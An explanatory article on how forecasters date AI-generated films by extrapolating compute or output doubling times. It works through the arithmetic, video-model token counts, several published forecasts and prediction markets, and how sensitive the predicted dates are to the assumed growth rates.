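# Forecasting AI video from compute doubling times, and where such forecasts fail

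## What is a doubling-time forecast of AI video?

A doubling-time forecast of AI video is an estimate of when video-generating systems will reach some stated ability, such as producing a full-length film. The forecaster picks a growing quantity, usually computing power, and assumes it will keep doubling at a fixed interval. They then calculate a date by multiplying that interval by the number of doublings between today's level and the level the target requires. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only these two numbers. Whether the date is meaningful depends on what those numbers represent, which depends on how video models use computing power.

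### How a video model makes a clip

Most video generators since 2024 are diffusion transformers. William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the design for still images in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). Earlier image generators started from random noise and removed it step by step, using a type of network called a U-Net. Peebles and Xie kept this procedure but replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. OpenAI built its Sora video model the same way and outlined the steps in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024).

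A separate network first compresses the video. *RGBX-Next* (2026) gives the typical ratio in recent models as 8 in height, 8 in width and 4 in time. The model then cuts each compressed frame into squares of two by two, and each square becomes a token. One token therefore covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames. For the Wan family of video models, *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026) gives a formula for the total that simplifies to

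N = ((frames − 1)/4 + 1) × (height/16) × (width/16).

An 81-frame clip at 480 × 832 pixels, which lasts about five seconds at 16 frames per second, comes to 21 × 30 × 52 = 32,760 tokens. *SQuad* (Karnewar, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for Wan 2.1.

To generate a clip, the software fills a grid of that size with random noise. The transformer takes in the noisy tokens and the text prompt and estimates the direction toward clean video. The software shifts the tokens slightly in that direction, then repeats the process. In Wan 2.2 5B, the main model in Karnewar and colleagues' experiments, the tokens pass through 30 blocks on every run of the network, and the default is 100 runs per clip. Each block contains a self-attention step, in which every token draws on every other. Once the noise is gone, a decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. To train the network, engineers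 add noise to real, captioned videos and adjust the network until it can predict the clean original.

A language model produces text one token at a time, whereas a diffusion transformer works on a whole clip at once. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a summary of an interview with OpenAI's video team, credits this with avoiding the loss of quality that builds up when a model generates frame by frame. But all the clip's tokens have to fit into one computation. The computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, called the context length, so a clip twice as long takes more than twice as much. To make longer videos, people usually chain clips together, each conditioned on the one before, and the picture drifts as the chain grows.

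### Training compute and inference compute

Engineers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A developer uses training compute once, to produce the model. Generating each clip then takes further compute, called inference compute.

Training and inference can both be expensive. Karnewar and colleagues modified an existing video model because they considered it prohibitively expensive to train one from scratch. An example for inference is *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute film that the startup Higgsfield AI made entirely from generated footage. The company spent $400,000 of the film's $500,000 budget on compute, according to Hindustan Times' *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*. The first 25 minutes alone took 16,181 generations to produce 253 finished shots, or about 64 generations per shot.

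The two kinds of compute also affect different properties of the video. OpenAI showed samples from the same prompts improving markedly as training compute rose. The operator chose the length of a Sora clip, up to a minute, at generation time by setting the size of the noise grid. The premise that "compute doubles every six months" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster specifies which kind of compute.

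### The arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period. The time it takes to double, D, is then constant as well. If the quantity stands at Q₀ today, then after a time t it stands at

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/D).

Let K be the required growth factor, meaning that the target needs K times today's level. The quantity reaches that level at the time T for which 2^(T/D) = K. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives

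T = D × log₂(K).

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Suppose a target needs 100 times as much compute as today's models use. Six doublings give a factor of 64 and seven give 128, and the exact number is log₂(100) ≈ 6.64. If compute doubles every six months, the wait is 6.64 × 6 ≈ 40 months, or 3.3 years. A target that needs 200 times as much compute would take one more doubling, or another six months.

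Researchers often publish trends as a yearly growth factor, g, the multiple that a quantity reaches after twelve months. A year contains 12/D doublings when D is in months, so g = 2^(12/D), and therefore

D = 12 / log₂(g) months.

Fourfold growth a year means a doubling time of six months. The factor g is a multiple, not a percentage, so growth of 60% a year means g = 1.6 and a doubling time of 17.7 months.

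Many forecasters work with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Its yearly growth factor is therefore the product of the growth factors for each. The research group Epoch AI uses an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) that algorithms for computer vision improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 2.5, or a doubling every nine months. If physical compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows tenfold a year and doubles every 3.6 months. It then rises a hundredfold in two years, compared with 3.3 years for physical compute alone.

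### Extrapolating an input or an output

Some forecasters extrapolate compute, which is an input, so they also need an assumption about what that compute will make possible. Epoch AI published a carefully specified model of this type in 2023. It forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, rather than video. The model multiplies projections of spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency. The product is the effective compute available each year, and the forecast date is the year it exceeds the amount required for transformative AI.

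The amount of compute required has to be estimated separately. Epoch's researchers derived it from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data. They combined this with guesses about how much text a human judge would have to read before telling an AI's work from an expert's. One of the guesses, which Epoch called perhaps the most subjective number in the model, came from an internal poll and ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th. The estimate of available compute therefore rests mostly on historical data, while the estimate of required compute rests largely on judgment. A video forecaster who extrapolates compute also needs some reason to believe that a given number of FLOP yields a coherent film.

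Other forecasters skip compute and extrapolate an output, such as clip length, price per second, or generation rate (seconds of finished video per second of waiting). For example, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 made clips of 4 to 15 seconds in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*. Seedance 2.5, launched on July 31, generates up to 30 seconds in a single pass, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The maximum clip length doubled in a little under six months. Ninety minutes is 180 times 30 seconds, or 7.5 doublings, so clips would reach that length in less than four years at the same pace.

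No cause appears anywhere in that calculation. The longer clips may have come from a bigger training run, from cheaper attention, or from a commercial decision about what length to offer, and each of those would have a different future. Two data points also fit an exponential curve perfectly whatever the truth is. The starting point matters as well: OpenAI reported minute-long videos from Sora in February 2024, and a forecaster who measured from there to Seedance 2.5 would find that clips had become shorter. (A laboratory's best demonstration and a product's standard limit are not quite the same measure, which is part of the difficulty.)

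### What counts as the target

K has no value until the forecaster fixes the target, and people use "an AI-made film" for at least three different things.

One target is a 90-minute single-pass clip, which a model generates in one run without extension or editing. This is the easiest target to quantify. The clip would be 180 times as long as a Seedance 2.5 clip, but would take more than 180 times the computation because of how attention scales. The target doesn't specify content, so 90 minutes of a waterfall would meet it.

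Assembled films, which are edited together from many separately generated clips, already exist. *Hell Grind*, made from prompts that each produced only about 15 seconds of footage, was shown in May 2026 at a side event in Cannes, not the festival itself, as Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* pointed out. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, whose every image came from generative AI, opened in Los Angeles in December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* called it the first major theatrical release of its kind. About 31 people worked on it, and its director, Zack London, described a year of 60-hour weeks. K is already 1 for this target, so the only thing left to forecast is how fast the required money and labor will shrink.

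The most ambitious target is a good film made from one prompt. On Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, the question *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* gives the example of a 120-minute crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The film should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film. FutureSearch's version sets a minimum of 90 minutes and lists visuals, narrative, consistent characters and sound as separate criteria. Another Manifold question excludes any film for which a human stitched shots together or picked the best ones.

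Traders on the *Star Trek* question have asked whether it would count if a coding agent wrote the script, ordered the clips and edited them. One trader proposed that the system should qualify if a person could get one film for 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films for 20,000 seconds. Under that test, clips would not need to be longer than they are now, so clip length is the wrong quantity to extrapolate.

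The answer depends just as much on the required quality. In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander estimated the chance that AI would make a movie to a user's specifications by the start of 2028. He gave 40% for a short cartoon clip that roughly resembles the request and 2% for a movie as good as existing big-budget ones.

### The four assumptions

A forecast that starts from compute and ends with a film rests on four assumptions. A forecaster who extrapolates clip length or price states only the first, but the trend in either still depends on investment, methods and compute continuing to contribute as they have.

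1. The growth rate stays constant. The formula has a single D for the whole period, however long. Epoch AI did not assume this even in a model it described as fundamentally extrapolative: it capped spending on a training run at a share of world output and slowed algorithmic progress as it neared a ceiling.

2. The compute goes to video. Figures for the whole AI industry include the chips that run chatbots and coding agents, and companies can move chips from one use to another. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would wind down products that use its video models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that a trader quoted on Manifold.

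3. The forecaster knows how much compute the target needs. Better methods keep changing the amount. Karnewar and colleagues altered Wan 2.2 5B so that a clip takes 6 runs of the network in place of 100, with almost the same score on VBench, a standard set of video-quality tests (83.20 against 83.08). Other researchers have dropped the requirement that the model handle the whole clip at once. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* describes CausVid, in which a full-sequence diffusion model trains a second model to predict the next frame. Tianwei Yin, who co-developed it, explained in Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* that each step then involves only a small portion of the video, so the model can go on for much longer. An estimate of K that predates such a change will be too high.

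4. Reaching that compute delivers the ability. This is the hardest of the four to check in advance, because a film can fail for reasons unrelated to the quantity of computation.

*Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a hobbyist's July 2026 experiment in adapting a novel into a film with twelve AI models. The language model Claude Fable 5 coordinated most of the work. The finished film runs 6,454 seconds (nearly 108 minutes) and uses 849 clips; another 5,509 went unused. At ten cents per second, the price of the generator then at the top of one public ranking, the final cut would have cost $645 and all the footage $5,146. Enough inference compute for a feature-length film was therefore available for about $5,000.

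The maker nevertheless called the result a failure. The video generators gave dialogue to the wrong characters and confused left with right. Claude's first storyboard for a "feature-length" film ran to 49 minutes, and the language models lost track of corrections the maker had already requested. The maker expects developers to fix all of this by the end of 2027, and larger training runs may well help. But a forecaster cannot calculate that date from T = D × log₂(K), because K measures how much more of something a film needs, and nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to fix several of these faults.

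## What have forecasters predicted for AI video, and how did they get their dates?

Many people have predicted a date for AI-made films, but very few calculated it by counting compute doublings. Most published predictions about video give only a required growth factor, K, only a doubling time, D, or neither.

### A hundred times the budget

In 2022, the essayist Gwern Branwen made an early forecast in the comments under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, a user's review of OpenAI's new image generator. Another reader had imagined asking for an eight-second animation of robot penguins chasing a boy across a field. Branwen replied that video was one to three years away and that researchers had already solved it "conceptually". He thought a developer with 100 times the compute budget could build a DALL-E 2 for video straight away.

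He reasoned that a video is a long run of images. At 24 frames per second, an eight-second clip has 192 frames, so the same budget could produce either one clip or 192 separate pictures, and he expected most people to prefer the pictures. Going from one image to 192 takes 7.6 doublings, and his factor of 100 takes 6.6, so the two figures are of the same order of magnitude.

Branwen gave no doubling time, and he can't have derived "one to three years" from the factor of 100 alone. To fit 6.64 doublings into one to three years, the compute available for video would have had to double every 1.8 to 5.4 months. He was mostly counting on researchers to find ways to avoid the full computation, such as reusing frames and updating only a small part of each, before there was enough compute for the brute-force method.

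The date held up well. OpenAI announced Sora less than two years later, in February 2024, with clips of up to 60 seconds, as The Ankler's *An AI Movie Made in One Text Prompt* reported. The factor of 100 is much harder to check, because OpenAI did not disclose how much compute went into Sora, and Sora compresses video heavily before processing it, a shortcut of the general kind Branwen had in mind. The forecast was right about short clips and did not cover films, but its success is little evidence about whether 100 was the right number.

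In a companion comment, *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, Branwen argued that developers could make every compute budget ten times larger without wasting it, though he admitted that he knew of only one scaling law for diffusion models, an old one that "bends a little". He predicted that known techniques and more scale would fix DALL-E 2's garbled lettering, and in notes added in 2023 and 2026 he recorded that they had. Part of the improvement came from a change of design, though. When Google's Imagen did better soon afterwards, Branwen attributed this mainly to a much larger text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt, and a forecaster who tracked only total compute would have missed that change.

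### A thousandfold by 2028

Few forecasts of AI video state a doubling time for compute. The clearest one that does comes from an anonymous trader in the discussion of Scott Alexander's *Star Trek* / *Star Wars* question on Manifold. Around the turn of 2024–25, another trader had complained that Sora lacked object permanence (the principle that things continue to exist while out of view) and that nobody had proposed a way to add it.

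The trader replied that scale might be enough. Sora seemed about as good as Hunyuan, an open video model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The trader estimated that GPT-4 had about 2 trillion parameters, so only cost prevented someone from building a video model more than 100 times larger than Hunyuan. Training runs were doubling in size every five to six months, so by 2028 a successor to Sora should be about 1,000 (2^10) times more powerful.

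The trader assumed that Sora was trained more than a year before the forecast, which puts about 50 months between its training and early 2028. If compute doubles every five months, the fast end of the trader's range, that is enough time for the ten doublings the trader claimed, or a factor of 1,000. At six months per doubling, there is time for only 8.3 doublings, or a factor of about 320.

A larger gap is that the trader never estimated K. The trader fixed the date, worked out how much compute would grow by then, and assumed that would be enough, without saying whether stable objects need 10 times Sora's compute or 100,000 times. "More powerful" could also mean either that a model took more computation to train or that it makes better films. Another trader objected that the gains from enlarging language models might not carry over to diffusion models, and doubted that growth in context length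 like that of recent language models could stretch a 20-second clip to two hours. Someone replied that a system could run the video model once for each cut, which would solve the length problem without a longer context.

Another participant in the same discussion, a trader, argued that video lacked only compute, and estimated that existing hardware could make a five-second clip in a few minutes, or 24 minutes of video a day. At that rate, 90 minutes of footage would take less than four days, so by the trader's own estimate there was already enough compute to generate a film's running time. The remaining obstacles to making a film were consistency errors and other faults, which the trader mentioned only in passing.

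Nobody appears to have published a video equivalent of Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which forecasts transformative AI and estimates the required compute separately.

### Uzwyshyn's yearly doubling

Raymond Uzwyshyn did state both K and D in *The Evolution and Future of AI Video* (July 12, 2025), but he applied them to an output, the generation rate R. He asks when AI will generate a 90-minute film in an hour or less. The film lasts 5,400 seconds and an hour has 3,600, so the target is R = 1.5.

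For the starting point he took the fastest of the leading products that render a clip in advance. Runway's Gen-4 Turbo made 10 seconds of video in about 30, and Sora made 20 seconds in about 60, so both had R = 0.333. He then assumed that R would double every year, which he called conservative:

- 2026: R = 0.666. A 90-minute film would take about 135 minutes.
- 2027: R = 1.332. The film would take 67.6 minutes, just over the limit.
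- 2028: R = 2.664. The film would take 33.8 minutes.

The target falls between the second and third steps. Here K = 1.5 / 0.333 = 4.5, and log₂(4.5) = 2.17, so at one doubling a year it would be reached in 2.17 years, in September 2027. This agrees with Uzwyshyn's conclusion that such films are possible "by 2027", but his dates for shorter clips do not follow from the same assumption.

| Target | R needed | K | Doublings | Date from yearly doubling | Date in Uzwyshyn's conclusion |
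|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute clip in a minute | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.58 | February 2027 | 2026 |
| 90-minute film in an hour | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.17 | September 2027 | 2027 |
| Two-minute clip in a minute | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.58 | February 2028 | 2026 |

The earlier dates rest on TalkingMachines, a Character.AI system that already ran in real time (R = 1). It animates a speaking character from an audio track for video-call-style conversations, a much narrower task than generating arbitrary scenes from a description. Uzwyshyn's chart still uses its R of 1 as the value for 2025. If R doubled yearly from there, it would reach 1.5 in about seven months, in February 2026, 19 months before the date calculated in his text.

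His historical data do not show steady doubling either. The chart starts at R = 0.067 in 2023. In 2024 Runway's Gen-3 Alpha Turbo made a 10-second clip in 8.57 seconds, so R = 1.17. In 2025 its successor, Gen-4 Turbo, took about 30 seconds for the same length, and the best rate among the pre-rendered products fell to 0.333. That is a fivefold rise from 2023, or a doubling every ten months, which makes yearly doubling seem cautious, but it is also a fall of more than 70% from 2024.

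Uzwyshyn attributes the fall to developers turning to quality and consistency. But if a company can give up two-thirds of its speed for a better picture, R depends on what it chooses to sell as well as on what its technology can do. If he had written the essay in 2024 and started from 1.17, yearly doubling would have put the hour-long render about four months away. If he had started in 2025 from Google's Veo 3, which generated sound along with the picture but needed about 150 seconds for an 8-second clip, he would have arrived at the spring of 2030.

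R also doesn't measure whether the footage makes a film. Clips can be generated in parallel, so five copies of Gen-4 Turbo would have had a combined R of 1.67 and produced 90 minutes of footage in 54 minutes. In that sense the target was already within reach when the essay appeared, but nothing would have kept the characters or the plot consistent across the 540 ten-second clips. Uzwyshyn acknowledges that joining clips can damage the narrative, but the calculation doesn't account for this. Hindustan Times reports that Higgsfield AI took two weeks to make the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, including all the retakes.

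### Forecasts from people in the business

Researchers and executives tend to give dates without calculating them. Tianwei Yin, the co-developer of CausVid, told Scientific American that he expected systems to generate five minutes of video "by next year" and possibly an hour not long after. "Next year" is 2026, since the article discusses a recent agreement between Disney and OpenAI and treats early 2026 as still to come, which dates it to late 2025.

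Yin had in mind the frame-by-frame generation that CausVid uses, and to reach an hour he was counting on combining existing technologies. Going from five minutes to an hour takes 3.6 doublings, so if "not long after" meant a year, length would have to double every 3.3 months. Yin stated no such rate, and there is no reason to expect one, because a change of method can lift a limit all at once. His forecast also covers only duration, and an hour of continuous video may still have no story.

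Cristóbal Valenzuela, the chief executive of Runway, told the newspaper *El País* that AI could not yet keep characters and story consistent for 60 to 90 minutes but soon would, according to Scientific American. Runway sells AI video generation, so he has a commercial interest in customers and investors believing this. "Soon" also sets no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, which makes Veo, was similarly vague about timing when he spoke of high school students making feature-length AI films in the coming years.

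In April 2023 the film director Joe Russo, who sits on the boards of several AI companies, predicted a fully AI-generated movie within two years. Landymore, in *Three Years Ago Today* (2026), judged that nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had yet appeared. But a blockbuster is a higher bar than a movie, and *Hell Grind* was shown a month later. Russo was clearly wrong if he meant what he described elsewhere in the interview, a romantic comedy generated at home on request with the viewer in the lead.

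Elon Musk's prediction has the same problem. *Could Grok's Latest AI Video Tool Soon Make Movies?* (Tomorrow's World Today, 2026) reports that on June 17, 2026, he promoted a trailer made with his company xAI's video generator and wrote "Full movies by the end of this year". If films assembled by people count, other companies had already met that target. If he meant a good film from a single prompt, he expected xAI to do in about six months what most forecasters thought was years away. He gave no growth rate to support either reading.

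### Betting on early 2028

Scott Alexander's market has a fixed target and deadline, so traders estimate only the probability. They have been far more optimistic than Alexander, who gave 2% in February 2023. *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), from Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, shows the price jumping from about 30% to about 40% when OpenAI announced Sora. The price on Manifold was still 40% around the turn of 2024–25, and it was 38% in May 2025, just after Google released Veo 3. By April 2026 it had fallen to 26%. On June 10 it was back up to 32%, with 4,463 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that mirrors Manifold's listings.

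Some traders sold when OpenAI withdrew Sora in March 2026, but the fall from 40% to 26% is weak evidence on its own that anyone changed their mind about AI video. With a fixed deadline, the price can fall that much without any bad news. A 40% chance spread evenly over the 36 months before January 2028 is about 1.4% a month. If 15 months pass without such a film, the chance that one arrives in the remaining 21 is 26%. The even spread is a crude assumption. Most traders probably thought later months were likelier, in which case the price should have fallen less.

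The market price also depends on traders' guesses about Alexander's taste, because he decides whether a film counts as "pretty good". Traders have opened side markets on how he will rule. A related Manifold question requires only a film as good as *The Room*, which is famous for being bad. That question stood at 68% in September 2024, when the main market was near 40%.

In May 2025 the traders argued over whether each doubling of clip length is easier than the last. One said it is, because a model must learn a great deal of physics to go from a tenth of a second to a whole second, but needs hardly any new skill to go from a one-hour film to a two-hour film. Another asked how anyone could know this, and a third pointed out that Veo 3's eight-second clips still had faults and would need to become about 1,000 times longer. If the first trader is right, the doubling time for length should shrink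 as clips grow, but it should increase if keeping the plot and characters consistent becomes harder with length. Records of short clips can't show which will happen, because an eight-second clip hardly has a plot.

Terminator2, an AI system that trades on the market, gave a pessimistic estimate in spring 2026, putting the chance at 12–15%. Its stated reason was that going from a good one-minute clip to a two-hour film "is not a scaling problem", because a film also needs a coherent story, characters who develop, and performances.

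Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted dates for AI films, with wide uncertainty. For *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023), the median in March 2025 was July 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2027 to December 2035. In a question opened in 2022, users also forecast when a film made wholly by AI will top the chart of a popular streaming service. The median in October 2025 was June 2029, and the middle half ran from January 2027 to July 2038. Uzwyshyn's calculated date of September 2027 falls inside both ranges, though his target was much easier. Because the ranges span eight and eleven years, a forecast calculated to the month looks far too precise.

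FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasting software, examined essentially the same question as Alexander's in mid-2026. It called a studio-quality film generated from a prompt "highly improbable" by early 2028, since the film would have to meet all the criteria at once. FutureSearch also thought the market favored tools that keep filmmakers in control rather than systems that work alone.

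Part of FutureSearch's case rests on the length of single clips, which it put at roughly 8 to 20 seconds for the leading systems. That range was outdated within weeks, when Seedance 2.5 reached 30 seconds. Clip length was never the most important part of the case, because FutureSearch also describes a way to succeed without longer clips, by having a language model run the whole production from script to final edit. FutureSearch considered this plausible enough to give success a non-trivial probability.

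The hobbyist behind *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* tried a version of that approach in July 2026. He is confident that developers will fix its faults by the end of 2027, partly because of "lines on the graph" and partly because earlier AI faults disappeared. In the comments below the post, he was slightly less optimistic, allowing two years for films that are no longer obviously silly. He wrote that progress had been slower than he had expected in January because the leading laboratories had stopped competing to have the best video generator.

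## How far does the predicted date move when the doubling time changes?

In the formula T = D × log₂(K), the wait T is proportional to the doubling time D. If a forecaster assumes that compute doubles every six months and it really takes nine, the wait will be 50% longer than predicted, whatever the target. The error in years grows with the number of doublings needed. The predicted date is six months too early for a target two doublings away, and more than four years too early for one 17 doublings away.

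Misjudging the required growth factor, K, by a factor of ten moves the predicted date by 3.32 doublings, because log₂(10K) = log₂(K) + 3.32. The date moves later if the target needs ten times as much compute as the forecaster thought, and earlier if it needs a tenth as much. At six months per doubling, the shift is about 20 months, whether K was a hundred or a million.

### From 15 seconds to 90 minutes

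A 90-minute clip made in a single pass would be 360 times as long as the longest clip that Seedance 2.0 made in early 2026, which was 15 seconds. If the compute needed for a clip rises in proportion to its length, K = 360, which takes log₂(360) = 8.49 doublings. If it rises with the square of the length, K = 360² = 129,600, which takes twice as many doublings, 16.98. The actual number lies between the two, because only the self-attention step scales with the square of the length.

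The table gives the wait for each case. It assumes that the compute a developer can afford for one clip doubles every D months, that all the increase goes into making the clip longer, and that the method stays the same. The calendar years assume the wait starts in December 2026.

| Doubling time (D) | Cost proportional to length | Cost rises with the square of length |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 2.4 years (2029) | 4.8 years (2031) |
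| 6 months | 4.2 years (2031) | 8.5 years (2035) |
| 9 months | 6.4 years (2033) | 12.7 years (2039) |
| 12 months | 8.5 years (2035) | 17.0 years (2043) |
| 24 months | 17.0 years (2043) | 34.0 years (2060) |

All five doubling times have some basis, though none of them measures the compute that developers use for a video clip. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) cites 3.4 months as the doubling time of AI training compute from 2012 to 2018. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has more recently grown by a factor of 4.17 a year, doubling in just under six months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and that their hardware cost doubled roughly every twelve. Twenty-four months is the pace of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction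 about the number of transistors on a chip.

A forecaster can put the 90-minute clip anywhere from 2029 to 2060 just by choosing among published growth rates and two formulas for the compute a clip needs. Different assumptions can also give the same wait. It is 8.5 years if compute doubles every six months and the amount needed grows with the square of clip length, and also if compute doubles every twelve months and the amount needed is proportional to length.

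### Which differences matter most

If the compute needed is proportional to clip length, doubling D delays the predicted date for a 90-minute clip as much as multiplying K by 360 would. A large error in K can therefore move the date less than a moderate error in D.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a forecast about AI agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper rates each system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the system completes half the time. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR calculated that a tenfold error in its measurements would shift the arrival of a given ability by only about two years, which agrees with 3.32 doublings × 7 months = 23 months. But when the researchers fitted the trend to 2024 and 2025 alone, the date for month-long tasks moved about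 2.5 years earlier, a larger shift than the tenfold error would cause.

The predicted date also depends on which measure of compute the forecast uses. Total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which is a doubling every seven months. The capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is a doubling every nine months. A forecast could use either as "the growth of AI compute". If the compute needed rises in proportion to clip length, the wait for the 90-minute clip is 4.9 years using total capacity and 6.4 years using quarterly sales.

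Other choices have smaller effects. Raising the growth factor from 4 to 4.17 a year brings the date forward by about six weeks. Starting from Seedance 2.5's 30-second clips removes one doubling if compute is proportional to clip length, and two if it grows with the square of the length. At six months per doubling, that brings the date forward by six months or a year.

The predicted date moves further when growth is slower than expected than when it is faster by the same amount. Suppose a forecaster expects two doublings a year, give or take one. At three a year, the proportional-cost clip arrives in 2.8 years, 1.4 years earlier than the central estimate. At one a year, it arrives in 8.5 years, 4.2 years later. A forecaster who considers only the range of growth rates may not notice this asymmetry.

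### Uzwyshyn's forecast at other doubling times

Uzwyshyn's target, generating a 90-minute film in an hour, was 2.17 doublings away from his starting point of July 2025. At one doubling a year, it would be reached in September 2027. If the generation rate, R, doubles every six months, the wait is 13 months and the date becomes August 2026. If it doubles every 24 months, the wait is 52 months and the date becomes November 2029.

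The longer doubling time is four times the shorter one, but the predicted dates are only 39 months apart because few doublings are needed to reach the target. Uzwyshyn's essay also covers Kling 1.6, a Chinese model that took about 240 seconds to make a 10-second clip (R = 0.0417). If he had started from that product, K would have been 36, or 5.17 doublings. The predicted dates for doubling times of 6, 12 and 24 months would have been February 2028, September 2030 and November 2035, a spread of almost eight years.

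### How sources of growth combine

Compute grows for several reasons at once, and their yearly growth factors multiply. In the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, so performance grew 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56× a year. Either source of growth alone would have doubled performance in 17.7 months, but together they doubled it in about nine.

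Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the numbers of doublings per year add up. When D is in years, 1/D is the number of doublings per year, and for the sources that forecasters usually consider,

1/D = 1/D(hardware) + 1/D(spending) + 1/D(algorithms).

Here "hardware" means the amount of computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that this improves 1.35× a year and that algorithms for AI models improve 3× a year. The example below uses the yearly growth in the hardware cost of leading supercomputers, 1.9×, for spending. The last two columns show the combined doubling time and the wait for a 360-fold increase if the source in that row stops growing and the others continue.

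| Source | Growth per year | Doublings per year | D if it stops | Wait if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.35× | 0.43 | 4.8 months | 3.4 years |
| Spending | 1.9× | 0.93 | 5.9 months | 4.2 years |
| Algorithms | 3× | 1.58 | 8.8 months | 6.2 years |

With all three growing, D is 4.1 months and the wait is 2.9 years. Algorithms contribute the most, but their growth rate is the least certain. Across Epoch's range of 2× to 6× a year, the wait falls from 3.6 years to 2.2. Algorithmic efficiency may improve at a different rate for video models. A forecaster who counts algorithmic progress must also define K by the compute the target would need with today's methods. Lowering K because a more efficient method is expected would count the same gain twice.

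The doubling time would rise if one source of compute growth ran out. Epoch AI attributes the growth of training compute to faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips (1.69×) and longer training runs (1.53×). Together these give a doubling every 6.4 months, slightly slower than the directly measured trend because many models lack data on one or more of the three. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), because a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. If that happens and the other two rates hold, the doubling time rises to 9.6 months, and the wait for a 360-fold increase goes from about four and a half years to nearly seven. Developers could offset some of this slowdown by buying chips faster.

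The addition rule also doesn't show whether one source depends on another. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that require compute. In their model, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute after a short adjustment period, so if compute growth halves, the other growth rates halve too.

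The combined doubling time depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. In the table, hardware and spending together contribute 1.36 doublings a year. If that rate halved and algorithmic progress were unaffected, the combined doubling time would rise from 4.1 to 5.3 months. If algorithmic progress halved as well, it would rise to 8.2 months. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute growth, but they call this assumption contestable. It rules out AI systems rapidly improving algorithms without more compute. A forecaster who expects that to happen should treat algorithmic progress as more independent of compute.

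### When growth slows partway

If growth slows after a time s, from a doubling time of D₁ to a longer one, D₂, the wait becomes

T = s + D₂ × (log₂(K) − s/D₁).

The term s/D₁ is the number of doublings completed before the slowdown. Suppose the compute available for the 90-minute clip doubles every six months for two years and every twelve months after that. Four doublings happen in the first two years. If the compute needed is proportional to clip length, 4.49 doublings remain, each taking a year, so the clip arrives after 6.5 years. At a steady six months per doubling, it would have arrived after 4.2 years.

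With square-law cost, 12.98 doublings remain after the first two years, and the slowdown lengthens the total wait from 8.5 to 15.0 years. It adds 6.5 years here and 2.2 in the other case, because the more distant target has more doublings left when growth slows.

Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern in their forecast of AI agents. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at its earlier pace until about 2028 and then slows. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 under the earlier trend. The delay is seven years for AI that completes such tasks 80% of the time, which arrives later in both cases. They tested part of the model on two families of language models and found that time horizon rose with training compute roughly as they had assumed, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest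 models. If that leveling off continues, the delays would be longer than the model predicts.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and that growth has since slowed to 2.5× a year. Someone who extrapolated the 2023 rate from January 2024 would have expected a 360-fold increase by April 2027. At 2.5× a year, the same increase would take until June 2030.

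The doubling time can also change slightly with each doubling, which is harder to spot in the data. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes 10% longer than the one before. The clip whose compute grows in proportion to its length then takes 6.2 years instead of 4.2, and the clip whose compute grows with the square of its length takes 20.2 years instead of 8.5. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the waits shrink to 3.0 and 4.2 years. The doublings then never add up to more than five years, however many the target needs, so the formula would predict video of any length by the end of 2031. Few people would accept that prediction, but a 10% change per doubling would be hard to rule out from a few years of records.

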